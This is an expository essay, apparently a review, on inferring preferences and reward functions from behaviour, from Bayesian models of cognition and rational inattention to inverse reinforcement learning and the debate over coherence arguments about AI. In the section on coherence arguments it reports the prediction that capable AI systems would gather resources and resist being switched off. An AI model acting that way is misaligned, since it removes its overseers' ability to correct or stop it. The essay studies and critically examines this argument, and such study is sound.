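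For likelihoods, Bowers and Davis discuss the Bayesian reader, a model of how people recognise words. To work out how likely a set of marks is to be a given word, the model needs a code for the positions of letters. The original code couldn't explain why a glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognise "table", so the modellers replaced it with one that could.

The example of convenient utilities comes from football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. The researchers who found this suggested that goalkeepers are maximising something other than saves, because letting in a goal feels worse if they haven't jumped. This is believable, but if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that they maximise saves.

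*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that modellers also choose which tasks to study, so a list of successes may not be representative.

*How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, the reply by Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), distinguishes a model from a framework. A model of how people judge speed can be wrong. The Bayesian framework is a set of tools for building models and, like the germ theory of disease, can't be refuted directly. Researchers should judge it by whether those models make new predictions that turn out to be right. The paper adds that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, which are harder to see because researchers don't have to state them.

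They also point out that the parts need not be adjustable. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested people's predictions about everyday quantities in 2006, taking the priors from data on those quantities and deriving the best predictions from those priors. Researchers could do the same for speed by measuring how fast things move across people's field of view.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, agree that frameworks should be judged by what they produce, and say they never claimed Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than others. They object that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with serious rivals, and that the models rarely predict anything new. This is the better argument. Germ theory became convincing because biologists could look for the germ behind each disease under a microscope. The prior for slow speeds had no comparable support when Weiss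 proposed it.

Griffiths and colleagues also complained that their critics had picked convenient examples. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison answered this kind of complaint with a broad review of experiments in which people's perceptual decisions fell short of the best possible. They sorted the failures into eight classes, including overconfidence, giving one sense too much weight, and balancing speed and accuracy badly. Lieder and Griffiths mention an example of the last, in which people who were paid for quick, accurate judgements gathered more evidence than they should have before answering.

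Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal, though they don't conclude that it is bad. They recommend instead building detailed models of how people do each task, with whatever flaws the evidence supports. A defender of resource rationality could say that these flaws are what she means by constraints.

### Starting with the fewest constraints

In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) takes this view to its extreme. He defines a constraint as anything in a person's psychology that makes her do worse at a given task. Everyone therefore does as well as her constraints allow, since any shortfall must be due to another constraint. He accepts that this makes optimality unfalsifiable and regards it as an advantage. If a model fails, the mistake must be in its list of constraints, so testing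 the model tests only its claims about constraints.

His example is someone who has to judge what properties a new object has from earlier examples. He compares four hypotheses about her, each of which adds a constraint:

| | Added constraint | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She can't perceive everything, so she has to infer some of it | Exact Bayesian inference |
| 2 | Her memory is finite | The best approximation her memory allows |
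| 3 | Considering each possibility uses energy | A rougher approximation |
| 4 | She considers fewer possibilities than her energy allows | A rougher one still |

One person counts as more rational than another only if her constraints are some, but not all, of the other's. Each hypothesis claims that a person has the constraints listed so far and no others. Evidence can establish that she has the listed constraints, because a limited memory, for example, will affect her behaviour once the task is hard enough, and it can refute the claim that she has no others, because a further constraint will eventually affect her behaviour too.

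So the data will eventually refute hypothesis 1 if hypothesis 2 is true, but they will never refute hypothesis 2, because her memory might always fail on the next, harder task. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that researchers should start with the fewest constraints and add another only when the data can't be explained without it. If they do, they will eventually reach the true hypothesis and never abandon it.

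A researcher might instead assume a memory limit before seeing any sign of one. If she never gives up this assumption, she will never find out that someone has no limit. But if she drops it after enough good performances, she may do so just before the limit appears, and so abandon a true hypothesis. This is a good reason to add constraints one at a time, even for those who don't believe that people are nearly perfect.

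The fourth constraint is a problem, however. Most people would call someone suboptimal if she considers too few possibilities when she has the energy for more. Calling her carelessness a constraint makes her optimal by definition, but it doesn't explain why she is careless. Fleig-Goldstein recognises this danger and says that the constraint must be the conditions in which people do badly, not the bad performance itself. "She forgets words on lists of more than eight" does make a prediction, but it would make the same one without the assumption of optimality. That assumption adds something only when it turns a constraint into a prediction about behaviour the researcher hasn't yet seen, such as which words she will forget.

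The argument also treats a single answer that breaks Bayes' rule as proof that someone isn't an ideal reasoner. In a real experiment, the participant may have pressed the wrong key. If researchers allow for such slips, no single answer refutes hypothesis 1, and they have to decide how many wrong answers are enough to reject it.

Even without slips, the guarantee applies only in the long run. Suppose nobody can remember more than 40 words, and psychologists have tested people on lists of up to 30. Following Fleig-Goldstein's advice, they would wrongly say that memory has no limit. His proof doesn't establish how many more experiments they need or how likely they are to be right after the next hundred. So a psychologist can't use it to judge how far to trust a model fitted to 43 people guessing bus times. Gauthier and colleagues' bounds for shoppers do at least give a number of purchases that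 is enough.

Finally, the advice applies only when one list of constraints contains another. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that there is no asymmetry between "her memory is limited" and "her energy is limited". The same is true in many disputes. For example, people who adjust too little from an anchor may be saving time, or they may have taken the anchor as a hint. Each explanation adds a different constraint or belief, so his argument gives no reason to try either one first. He also restricts the advice to features that people share, because testing someone changes her, and a researcher who wants to try again under the original conditions needs a new subject.

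### Attention with an unknown cost

Economists have found a way to test one resource-rational theory, rational inattention, without knowing the constraint on attention. In this theory, which Christopher Sims developed in 2003, people decide how much attention to give something by weighing the benefits against the effort. A shopper may not cut back as her bank balance falls, even though she could check it for free, because checking takes attention.

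The cost of attention is invisible, so it might seem that some cost would explain any behaviour. In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed otherwise. They assumed that an economist knows the possible situations, how likely each one is, the utility of each action in each situation, and how often the person takes each action in each situation. The economist doesn't know what the person noticed or what noticing it cost her. The theory still requires two things of her choices:

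- Whenever she takes an action, no other available action would have been better on average in the situations where she takes it.
- Across several decisions, she could not have gained in total by moving the attention she paid in each one to another.

Suppose Ruth has to say whether a screen shows more red dots or more blue ones, and the two are equally likely. If there are more blue dots 60% of the times she says "red", she breaks the first condition however little attention she paid, because she would do better to say "blue" whenever she now says "red".

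Now suppose she gets £1 for a correct answer in one task and £10 in another, and cares only about the average amount she wins and the cost of attention. She is right 80% of the time for £1 and 70% of the time for £10. Her average winnings from one round of each are

0.8 × £1 + 0.7 × £10 = £7.80.

If she had paid the same two amounts of attention the other way round, she would have won

0.7 × £1 + 0.8 × £10 = £8.70.

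Whatever attention cost her, the total would have been the same, so she can't have been attending optimally. The cost cancels out, much as utilities do around a cycle of purchases that violates GARP. Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that if choices meet both conditions, they are optimal for some cost of attention.

The second condition depends on an auxiliary assumption, that a given amount of attention takes the same effort in both tasks. If Ruth was tired when she played for £10, her choices no longer contradict the theory. But an economist can mix the two tasks at random, so that Ruth is as tired for one as for the other.

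*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, 2023) reports experiments of this kind. Participants looked at screens of red and blue balls for as long as they liked, then chose between actions whose rewards depended on how many balls were red. The researchers varied the rewards. On the whole, people attended more closely when the rewards for doing so were higher, as the theory requires. If accuracy had fallen as the rewards rose, that would have contradicted the theory. In the bus experiments, too, people were more accurate when errors had worse consequences.

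A narrower version of the theory did worse. Many economists assume that the cost of attention is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty, measured by a quantity called Shannon entropy. For a choice between two equally likely answers, this gives

p/(1 − p) = e^(r/k),

where p is the chance of being right, r is the reward and k is the price of information. If Ruth is right 73% of the time for £1, k must be about £1, and she should be right 88% of the time for £2. The formula also makes it as easy to tell 49 red balls from 51 as to tell 10 from 90. Dean and Neligh found that people's responses to rewards didn't fit the formula, and that some screens were harder to tell apart than others.

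A more general formula that allows for both findings fit better. It has more adjustable parameters, so it was bound to fit at least as well. The harder test is whether the values estimated from these screens predict how people choose on new ones.

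## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

AI researchers also need to know whether a utility function fitted to some choices will predict others. A robot that copies a driver's movements is little use on a road she never took, but one that pursues her goals might be able to drive there. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent and infers the agent's reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

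Suppose an agent lives in two adjacent rooms. At each step it goes left or right, and going left from the left room keeps it there. Its *state* is its situation, here the room it is in, and its *actions* are left and right. Its *policy* is its rule for what to do in each state, and this agent's policy is always to go left. A *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each action in each state, and serves as the utility function when one decision leads to another. A maximiser seeks the largest total reward, discounting later rewards by a factor γ at each step, as a rational addict does each year.

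### Which rewards make going left the best policy

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards would make a given policy optimal. Take a policy that uses the same action everywhere, and suppose that reward depends only on the state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that action, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every a,

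P₁V ≥ PₐV, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

R lists the reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix. V lists the total discounted reward the agent would collect from each state by following its policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

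If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 5 in the left room and 3 in the right, V is 50 on the left and 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 on the right. Going left leads to the room with the higher value, so the policy is optimal. If we swap the rewards, V is 30 on the left and 32 on the right, so the agent ought to go right. In this example the condition holds exactly when the left room's reward is at least as high as the right room's.

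That rules out half the possibilities but leaves a great many. One of them is a reward of zero in both rooms, which makes every V zero and every action equally good. As Ng and Russell observed, zero reward everywhere satisfies the condition for any policy, just as universal indifference rationalises any purchases. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they therefore looked for a reward with further properties, such as making the observed policy beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Maximising the margin is a sensible way to choose a reward for training a robot, but the fact that an agent always goes left is no evidence that it likes the left room much more than the right.

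### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The problem gets worse when rewards can attach to actions. Suppose Ruth can walk straight to the station, for a reward of 6, or go by way of a bakery. She discounts the reward for the second half of the bakery route by a factor of 0.9, and no rewards count after she arrives. The table gives three reward functions she might have.

| Home to bakery | Bakery to station | Total by the bakery | Total if she has to stop at the bakery |
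|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 11 | −6 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In all three cases the bakery route is worth 5.6 and she walks straight to the station. The rewards differ only in when she gets them. In general, we can choose any number h(s) for each state and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ × (average h of the next state) − h(s).

Under potential shaping, the agent receives extra reward on entering a state and loses it again on leaving, so no choice changes. Setting h to 10 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere turns the first row into the second. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on an expert's behaviour can distinguish rewards that differ in this way, as long as the environment stays the same.

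The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks close the path from the bakery to the station, so anyone who walks to the bakery has to stop there. Ruth still goes straight to the station if she has the first or third reward function, but she goes to the bakery if she has the second. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists run the same risk when they infer preferences to predict the effects of a new policy. In their example, economists estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers, who faced one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used the estimates to predict the effects of a lower tax. Some such predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, but others aren't.

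An observer who sees what Ruth does after roadworks close the path can rule out some of the possible rewards. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The proof assumes that the agent sometimes takes a worse action, with a probability that depends in a known way on how much worse it is. If the agent never does, an observer can learn only which action is better, so rewards of many sizes still fit.

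Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, is harmless because the ranking of policies stays the same. Other ambiguities are more serious. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour doesn't determine the potential shaping, or the rewards in situations the agent never reaches. If Ruth's policy never takes her to the airport, we can't tell from her behaviour what she would do there. The environment can also include other people. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which a second player responds to the first player's policy. An observer who sees only one pair of policies may be unable to find a reward that reliably predicts the second player's response to every policy the first might use.

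An observer who can't change the environment has to make an assumption instead. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a common one, which is to fix the reward of one reference action in each state. If we give the path from the bakery a reward of zero, we get the third row of the table. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes favouring rewards that are mostly zero or that have a simple repeating structure, and a preference for zeros would also favour the third row. However, if Ruth's true rewards are those in the second row, the third row fits her behaviour perfectly but wrongly predicts that she will avoid the bakery during the roadworks. Rawat and Rust call the assumption about a reference action "far from innocuous" for this reason.

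Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough, namely that reward depends only on the state, as in the two rooms. The lecture note shows that behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant in environments where, roughly, adding a constant is the only potential shaping that leaves the reward dependent on the state alone.

### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

So far, the observer has known that the agent maximises its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent that always goes left could then be

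- a maximiser whose reward is higher on the left,
- a minimiser whose reward is higher on the right, or
- a creature of habit that goes left whatever its reward is.

Observing an agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward function. An agent that minimises −R makes the same choices in every environment as one that maximises R, and an agent acting from habit could make those choices in every environment too. In fact, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

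All these readings predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters mainly to someone who wants to help the agent. A robot that carries the agent to the left room gives a maximiser the room with more reward and a minimiser the room with less. If the robot can't tell which kind of agent it has, it can toss a coin to choose the room, and its average loss will then be half the most it could have lost. No other rule does better in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

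When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But a few extra lines turn that program into any of these pairs:

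- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero,
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with the 1-or-0 reward that makes any behaviour optimal, or
- a planner that takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that 1-or-0 reward.

These three are therefore about as simple as any pair can be, and none of them tells us what the agent wants.

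Simplicity favours a real maximiser only slightly over an agent that acts from habit. "It goes wherever the reward is highest" can be much shorter than a list of everything the agent does, but a habit can be described without such a list. "It does whatever a maximiser with that reward would do, but doesn't care" is only a few words longer than the description of the maximiser.

The true pair is probably longer. For a human, it has to include how far each choice falls short of the best one, and why. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to separate how much each person likes chocolate from how much the number influenced her, but her policy contains only the price she offers. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture.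 All their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

Even if the conjecture is wrong, we can't use simplicity to distinguish the true reward from its exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

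### What would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The simple assumption that people don't generally aim for what they like least would eliminate the minimiser. Behaviour can't supply such assumptions, but people often agree about what others want, so they must share some. Davidson similarly held that nobody can interpret a person without presupposing that she is roughly rational.

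Their example is a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and believe, given his confidence, that he does have them. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases given her beliefs about his cards. Watching her play when she can see Bob's cards would show which outcome she wants, but only to an observer who already assumes that she isn't trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

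They suggest that the algorithm Alice follows could also show what she wants, if it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is good. But an observer who reads the algorithm has to know that the number it computes stands for her chance of winning. Variable names may be a guide to this in a program, but brains have no such labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no statement about what *is* implies what *ought* to be. The comparison goes a little too far, because what Alice wants is a fact about her. Their theorem shows that we can't infer this fact from her behaviour alone, and their example suggests where else to look for evidence.

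### Mostly rational, with random mistakes

The usual remedy is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but are less likely to make costly ones. In the standard formula, the probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/k) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/k),

where the sum covers every available action b. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and then acting optimally, and k is the amount of noise. With two options this has the same form as the narrow version of rational inattention, in which k was the price of information. For Ruth, walking straight to the station is worth 6 and the bakery route is worth 5.6. If k is 1, she goes straight there 60% of the time. If k is 0.1, she does so 98% of the time.

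This formula is a normative assumption. It implies that an agent that goes left nine times out of ten has a higher Q for going left, which rules out the minimiser and the creature of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann think the assumption is too strong, because many human mistakes are systematic. If a smoker plans to quit but gives in every morning, a researcher using a noisy-rational model would infer that she wants a cigarette every morning. Some researchers have responded by modelling particular biases, such as impatience, and inferring them together with the preferences.

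The formula can also fit any behaviour if the modeller observes only one environment and can choose any rewards. Rawat and Rust show that when k is 1, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always gives a perfect fit. This adapts the 1-or-0 recipe to noisy choices. If Ruth goes straight to the station 60% of the time, we can give that path a reward of log 0.6, the path to the bakery log 0.4, and the path from the bakery zero.

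More environments make the formula testable. During the roadworks, these logarithmic rewards still predict that she will go straight to the station 60% of the time. Suppose she does so 98% of the time instead. With k still at 1, the gap between her two options has grown from 0.4 to about 4, so the closure has lowered the value of the bakery option by 3.6. Since she discounts the second path by 0.9, that path must be worth 4 to her. This is a new fit, so it doesn't yet support the model. But suppose the council then reopens the path and adds a shortcut that saves her half of it. If the modeller says beforehand what half the path is worth to her, he can calculate how often she will go straight to the station, and that prediction could be wrong.

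Finding the true reward matters less to researchers who only want to reproduce good behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This shows that the inferred rewards are useful for recommending routes, but not that they are what travellers care about, since rewards that differ by potential shaping would recommend the same routes until the roads changed.

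### Small errors in the model

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how a slightly wrong model of behaviour affects the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means the rankings are largely unrelated.

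Assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless, because it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking of policies.

A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose Ruth's true rewards are those in the first row of the table, she always takes the better route, and her discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9. The bakery route is then worth 5.2 to her, so she walks straight to the station. A researcher who assumes 0.9 could infer the rewards in the second row, 11 and −6, because at 0.9 they also imply that she should go straight there. But at 0.8, those rewards make the bakery route worth 11 − 0.8 × 6 = 6.2. If he later learns the correct factor and uses his inferred rewards to plan her walk, he will send her by the bakery. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below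 0.5, for both noisy-rational and perfectly rational agents.

They prove the same about errors in the researcher's beliefs about the environment. In their example, a robot that tries to go right on slippery ground moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, a robot that tries to go right always moves straight, so the first reward function makes it go right and the second makes it avoid going right. A researcher who is wrong about the ground can't tell which reward function he should have inferred.

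Small errors in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward just as wrong. According to the noisy-rational formula, an agent that goes left 50.1% of the time slightly prefers left, and one that goes left 49.9% of the time slightly prefers right, but nobody could tell the two agents apart without watching them for a very long time. Skalse and Abate admit that this is not very worrying in itself, because few agents care so little about what happens. But they show that requiring larger rewards doesn't solve the problem, partly because adding 100 to the reward in both rooms makes the rewards large without making the preference any stronger.

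These results all concern worst cases, so they don't show how often inferred rewards go badly wrong. If Ruth's discount factor were 0.899 and the researcher assumed 0.9, rewards of 452 for the path to the bakery and −496 for the path from it would mislead him in the same way as before. Those rewards are implausibly large for two short walks, and he could exclude them by limiting the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restrictions of this kind might help, but the researcher would then have to make sure that he hadn't excluded the true reward, which he can't do by observing Ruth's walks to the station.

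## Does calling an AI system a utility maximiser predict anything?

A researcher who infers Ruth's rewards from her walks has to assume she pursues them fairly well. Some people who worry about AI think they can make the same assumption about very capable AI systems before anyone has built one. They argue that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return, and that a capable enough system would notice this and stop.

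Suppose a program chooses which data centre stores a company's files. It prefers Paris to Oslo, Quito to Paris and Oslo to Quito, and pays a £2 fee for each move. Like the stamp collector, it keeps paying to move in a circle, and at one move an hour it spends £48 a day.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this kind of argument, known as a coherence argument, in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has often repeated it. If people could spot a flaw like the data-centre program's, a much cleverer system could too, so such systems should look to us like expected utility maximisers. Many writers go on to predict that these systems will gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help with almost any goal.

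### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion rules out no behaviour, because every policy maximises some utility function over whole histories, as the 1-or-0 recipe shows. A robot that twitches at random on the floor therefore counts as an expected utility maximiser, as does a program that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense of acting to bring something about, and neither would gather resources. A trader can't exploit them either, because they aren't trying to keep anything.

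Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which the axioms of expected utility require little more than transitive preferences. In that world, if the coherence argument worked, we could infer that an AI system was dangerous just from learning that its preferences were transitive. He thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but no theorem about utility implies that they will.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took the objection further. The axioms apply to someone's preferences at a single moment, among gambles she may never face, whereas the coherence argument is about what a system does over time. To apply the axioms to behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. Her preferences seem circular if the outcomes are places. But if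 the outcomes are whole journeys, she may have wanted the round trip, and no record of her travels could show that she was incoherent.

Ngo thinks that defining outcomes as states of the world at one moment is too strict, because it excludes some sensible goals. An author might want somebody to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, since the records might be lost or forged. The definition is also too lenient, because a traveller indifferent between all three cities could take any route.

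As with Ruth's apples, no behaviour can refute the claim that an AI system maximises some function of its history. The claim becomes testable if we add that the system cares only about which state it ends up in and prefers some of those states to others.

### Caring about outcomes

Some defenders of the coherence argument treat two histories as the same outcome if no designer or user would care about the difference and no selection process would act on it. Hardly anyone cares about the exact pattern of a robot's twitches, so a utility function over these outcomes can't rank one pattern above another. The claim that the robot maximises such a function, and isn't indifferent, then has some content. But that content comes from an assumption about which differences matter to the robot, and coherence doesn't imply that assumption.

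Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for results, and a system that wastes time going round in circles gets fewer rewards. Training should therefore favour systems that care about results and don't go in circles. This seems a much better argument, and Shah accepts arguments of this kind. It depends on facts about how developers train their systems, so it could be wrong about a system whose training rewarded something else.

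Grace (2021) replies differently in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An observer can always describe a system as coherent, but whether it is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. Grace describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start and has gained only morning classes that he can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and to keep his money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. So do the people who built it, and a rival program without the flaw has an advantage.

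Grace expects such changes to produce a less conflicted version of the original system. If a creature will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate such as twelve. It probably won't start wanting to ride a dolphin or carry out one exact series of twitches. So coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely, even if it never makes any impossible. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make people consistent about Allais's gambles.

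Shah agrees that this may turn a system with weak or conflicting goals into one with firm goals, but he disputes the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals. Grace accepts that the coherence argument doesn't obviously apply to a system without preferences.

It is also hard to say what a system's actual preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that part of a system might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. That seems to define preferences by behaviour again. Her best example avoids this problem. Two couples are sitting in parked cars, one because they are enjoying themselves and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but anyone listening at the windows could tell which one was likely to drive off.

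### An egg and a wedding album

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the premise of the coherence argument instead. Writers had cited several theorems as proof that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is open to avoidable losses. According to Thornley, none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows that an expected utility function fits someone's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, but it has nothing to do with losses. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

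Thornley mainly challenges the assumption that preferences are complete. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, her preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign the album the same value as the egg both with and without the dollar.

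This could leave her a dollar worse off, if she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album and then swaps the album for the egg alone. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which trades are coming and plans ahead, this rule protects her without ever making her act against a preference.

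She loses nothing by not maximising utility, but an observer could tell from her behaviour that she isn't doing so. If she had started with the album, she might have swapped it for the egg, so what she does with the album depends on what she has turned down before. No utility function over these items can both fit this pattern and rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone.

Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that people who summarise one in English can't be expected to list them all. He also proved that someone who will always name a price for a swap, and whom no trader can drain of money, can't have circular preferences. Thornley accepted this result but replied that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson had argued for all four conditions on the grounds that violating them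 can lead to avoidable losses, but his arguments for the three besides completeness rely on completeness.

Shah also replied that the complaint about completeness is much like his own, since both concern whether an AI system has to have preferences at all. They do overlap, but Thornley's example is more useful for testing, because the woman clearly cares about the egg and the album and still doesn't maximise anything simple.

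### When a goal helps to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. For example, we could in principle predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask which move would help it win.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* uses this idea to answer Shah. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that models the whole world and picks the action that maximises the robot's utility function, or one that prints "twitch" over and over. The shorter program predicts just as well, so the robot isn't goal-directed. Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that the longer program may need only a few more lines of code, because a utility function can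 be built out of the shorter program. Those lines still count against it if they don't improve the predictions.

Shah answered that this standard counts too many systems as having goals. Some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops are pursuing a goal, and nobody thinks those laptops will take over the world. Program length at least doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. And a system can have goals without being dangerous; a mouse is an example.

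Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation in 2018. They explained a system's behaviour by treating it either as an "agent", which has a utility function and usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random, or as a "device", which has no goal. They gave simpler utility functions more weight at the outset and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system was an agent.

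As a simplified example, suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. Each move we observe has a probability of 0.9 under the agent explanation and 0.6 under the device explanation. Each move then favours the agent explanation by 1.5 to 1, and ten moves favour it by about 58 to 1. But if somebody thinks of a device that gives each move a probability of 0.95, such as one that always follows the left-hand wall, the moves favour the device explanation instead. The result therefore depends on which devices we thought to include.

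### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for how well a utility function predicts a policy. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The score is meant to measure how strongly this behaviour suggests that the mouse is after the cheese.

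Give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it is trying to maximise this but makes mistakes, the noisy-rational formula gives

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably it pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that predicts the mouse best. Here that is about 0.69, which makes the formula predict exactly 80%.

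The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

The score can be read as evidence for the cheese model over coin-tossing. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, the cheese model makes that record about 47 times as probable as coin-tossing does. But we chose β after seeing the record, so even a mouse that moves at random will usually score a little above 0. For example, it scores 0.02 if it goes towards the cheese in 12 trials out of 20.

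A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can give such a mouse a negative score.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the utility function can include. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for pursuing cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. If its utility can depend on where it ends up, it scores 0.69, because a preference for being on the left predicts every move. If utility can depend on the mouse's own movements and everything it sees, any mouse that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers exclude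 a system's own actions from the utility function. For the same reason, they think there would be little point in scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it writes.

They tried the score on programs that had to cross a windy grid and reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they made a program act at random more often, its score fell towards 0, as it should. They also made the task easier by adding more goal squares. The program still behaved optimally, but its score for the true reward fell because more policies would have done well.

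The score stayed high when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the program. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true one. A researcher who didn't know the reward would have inferred too narrow a goal, but could correct the mistake by starting the program next to another goal square and seeing whether it stopped there.

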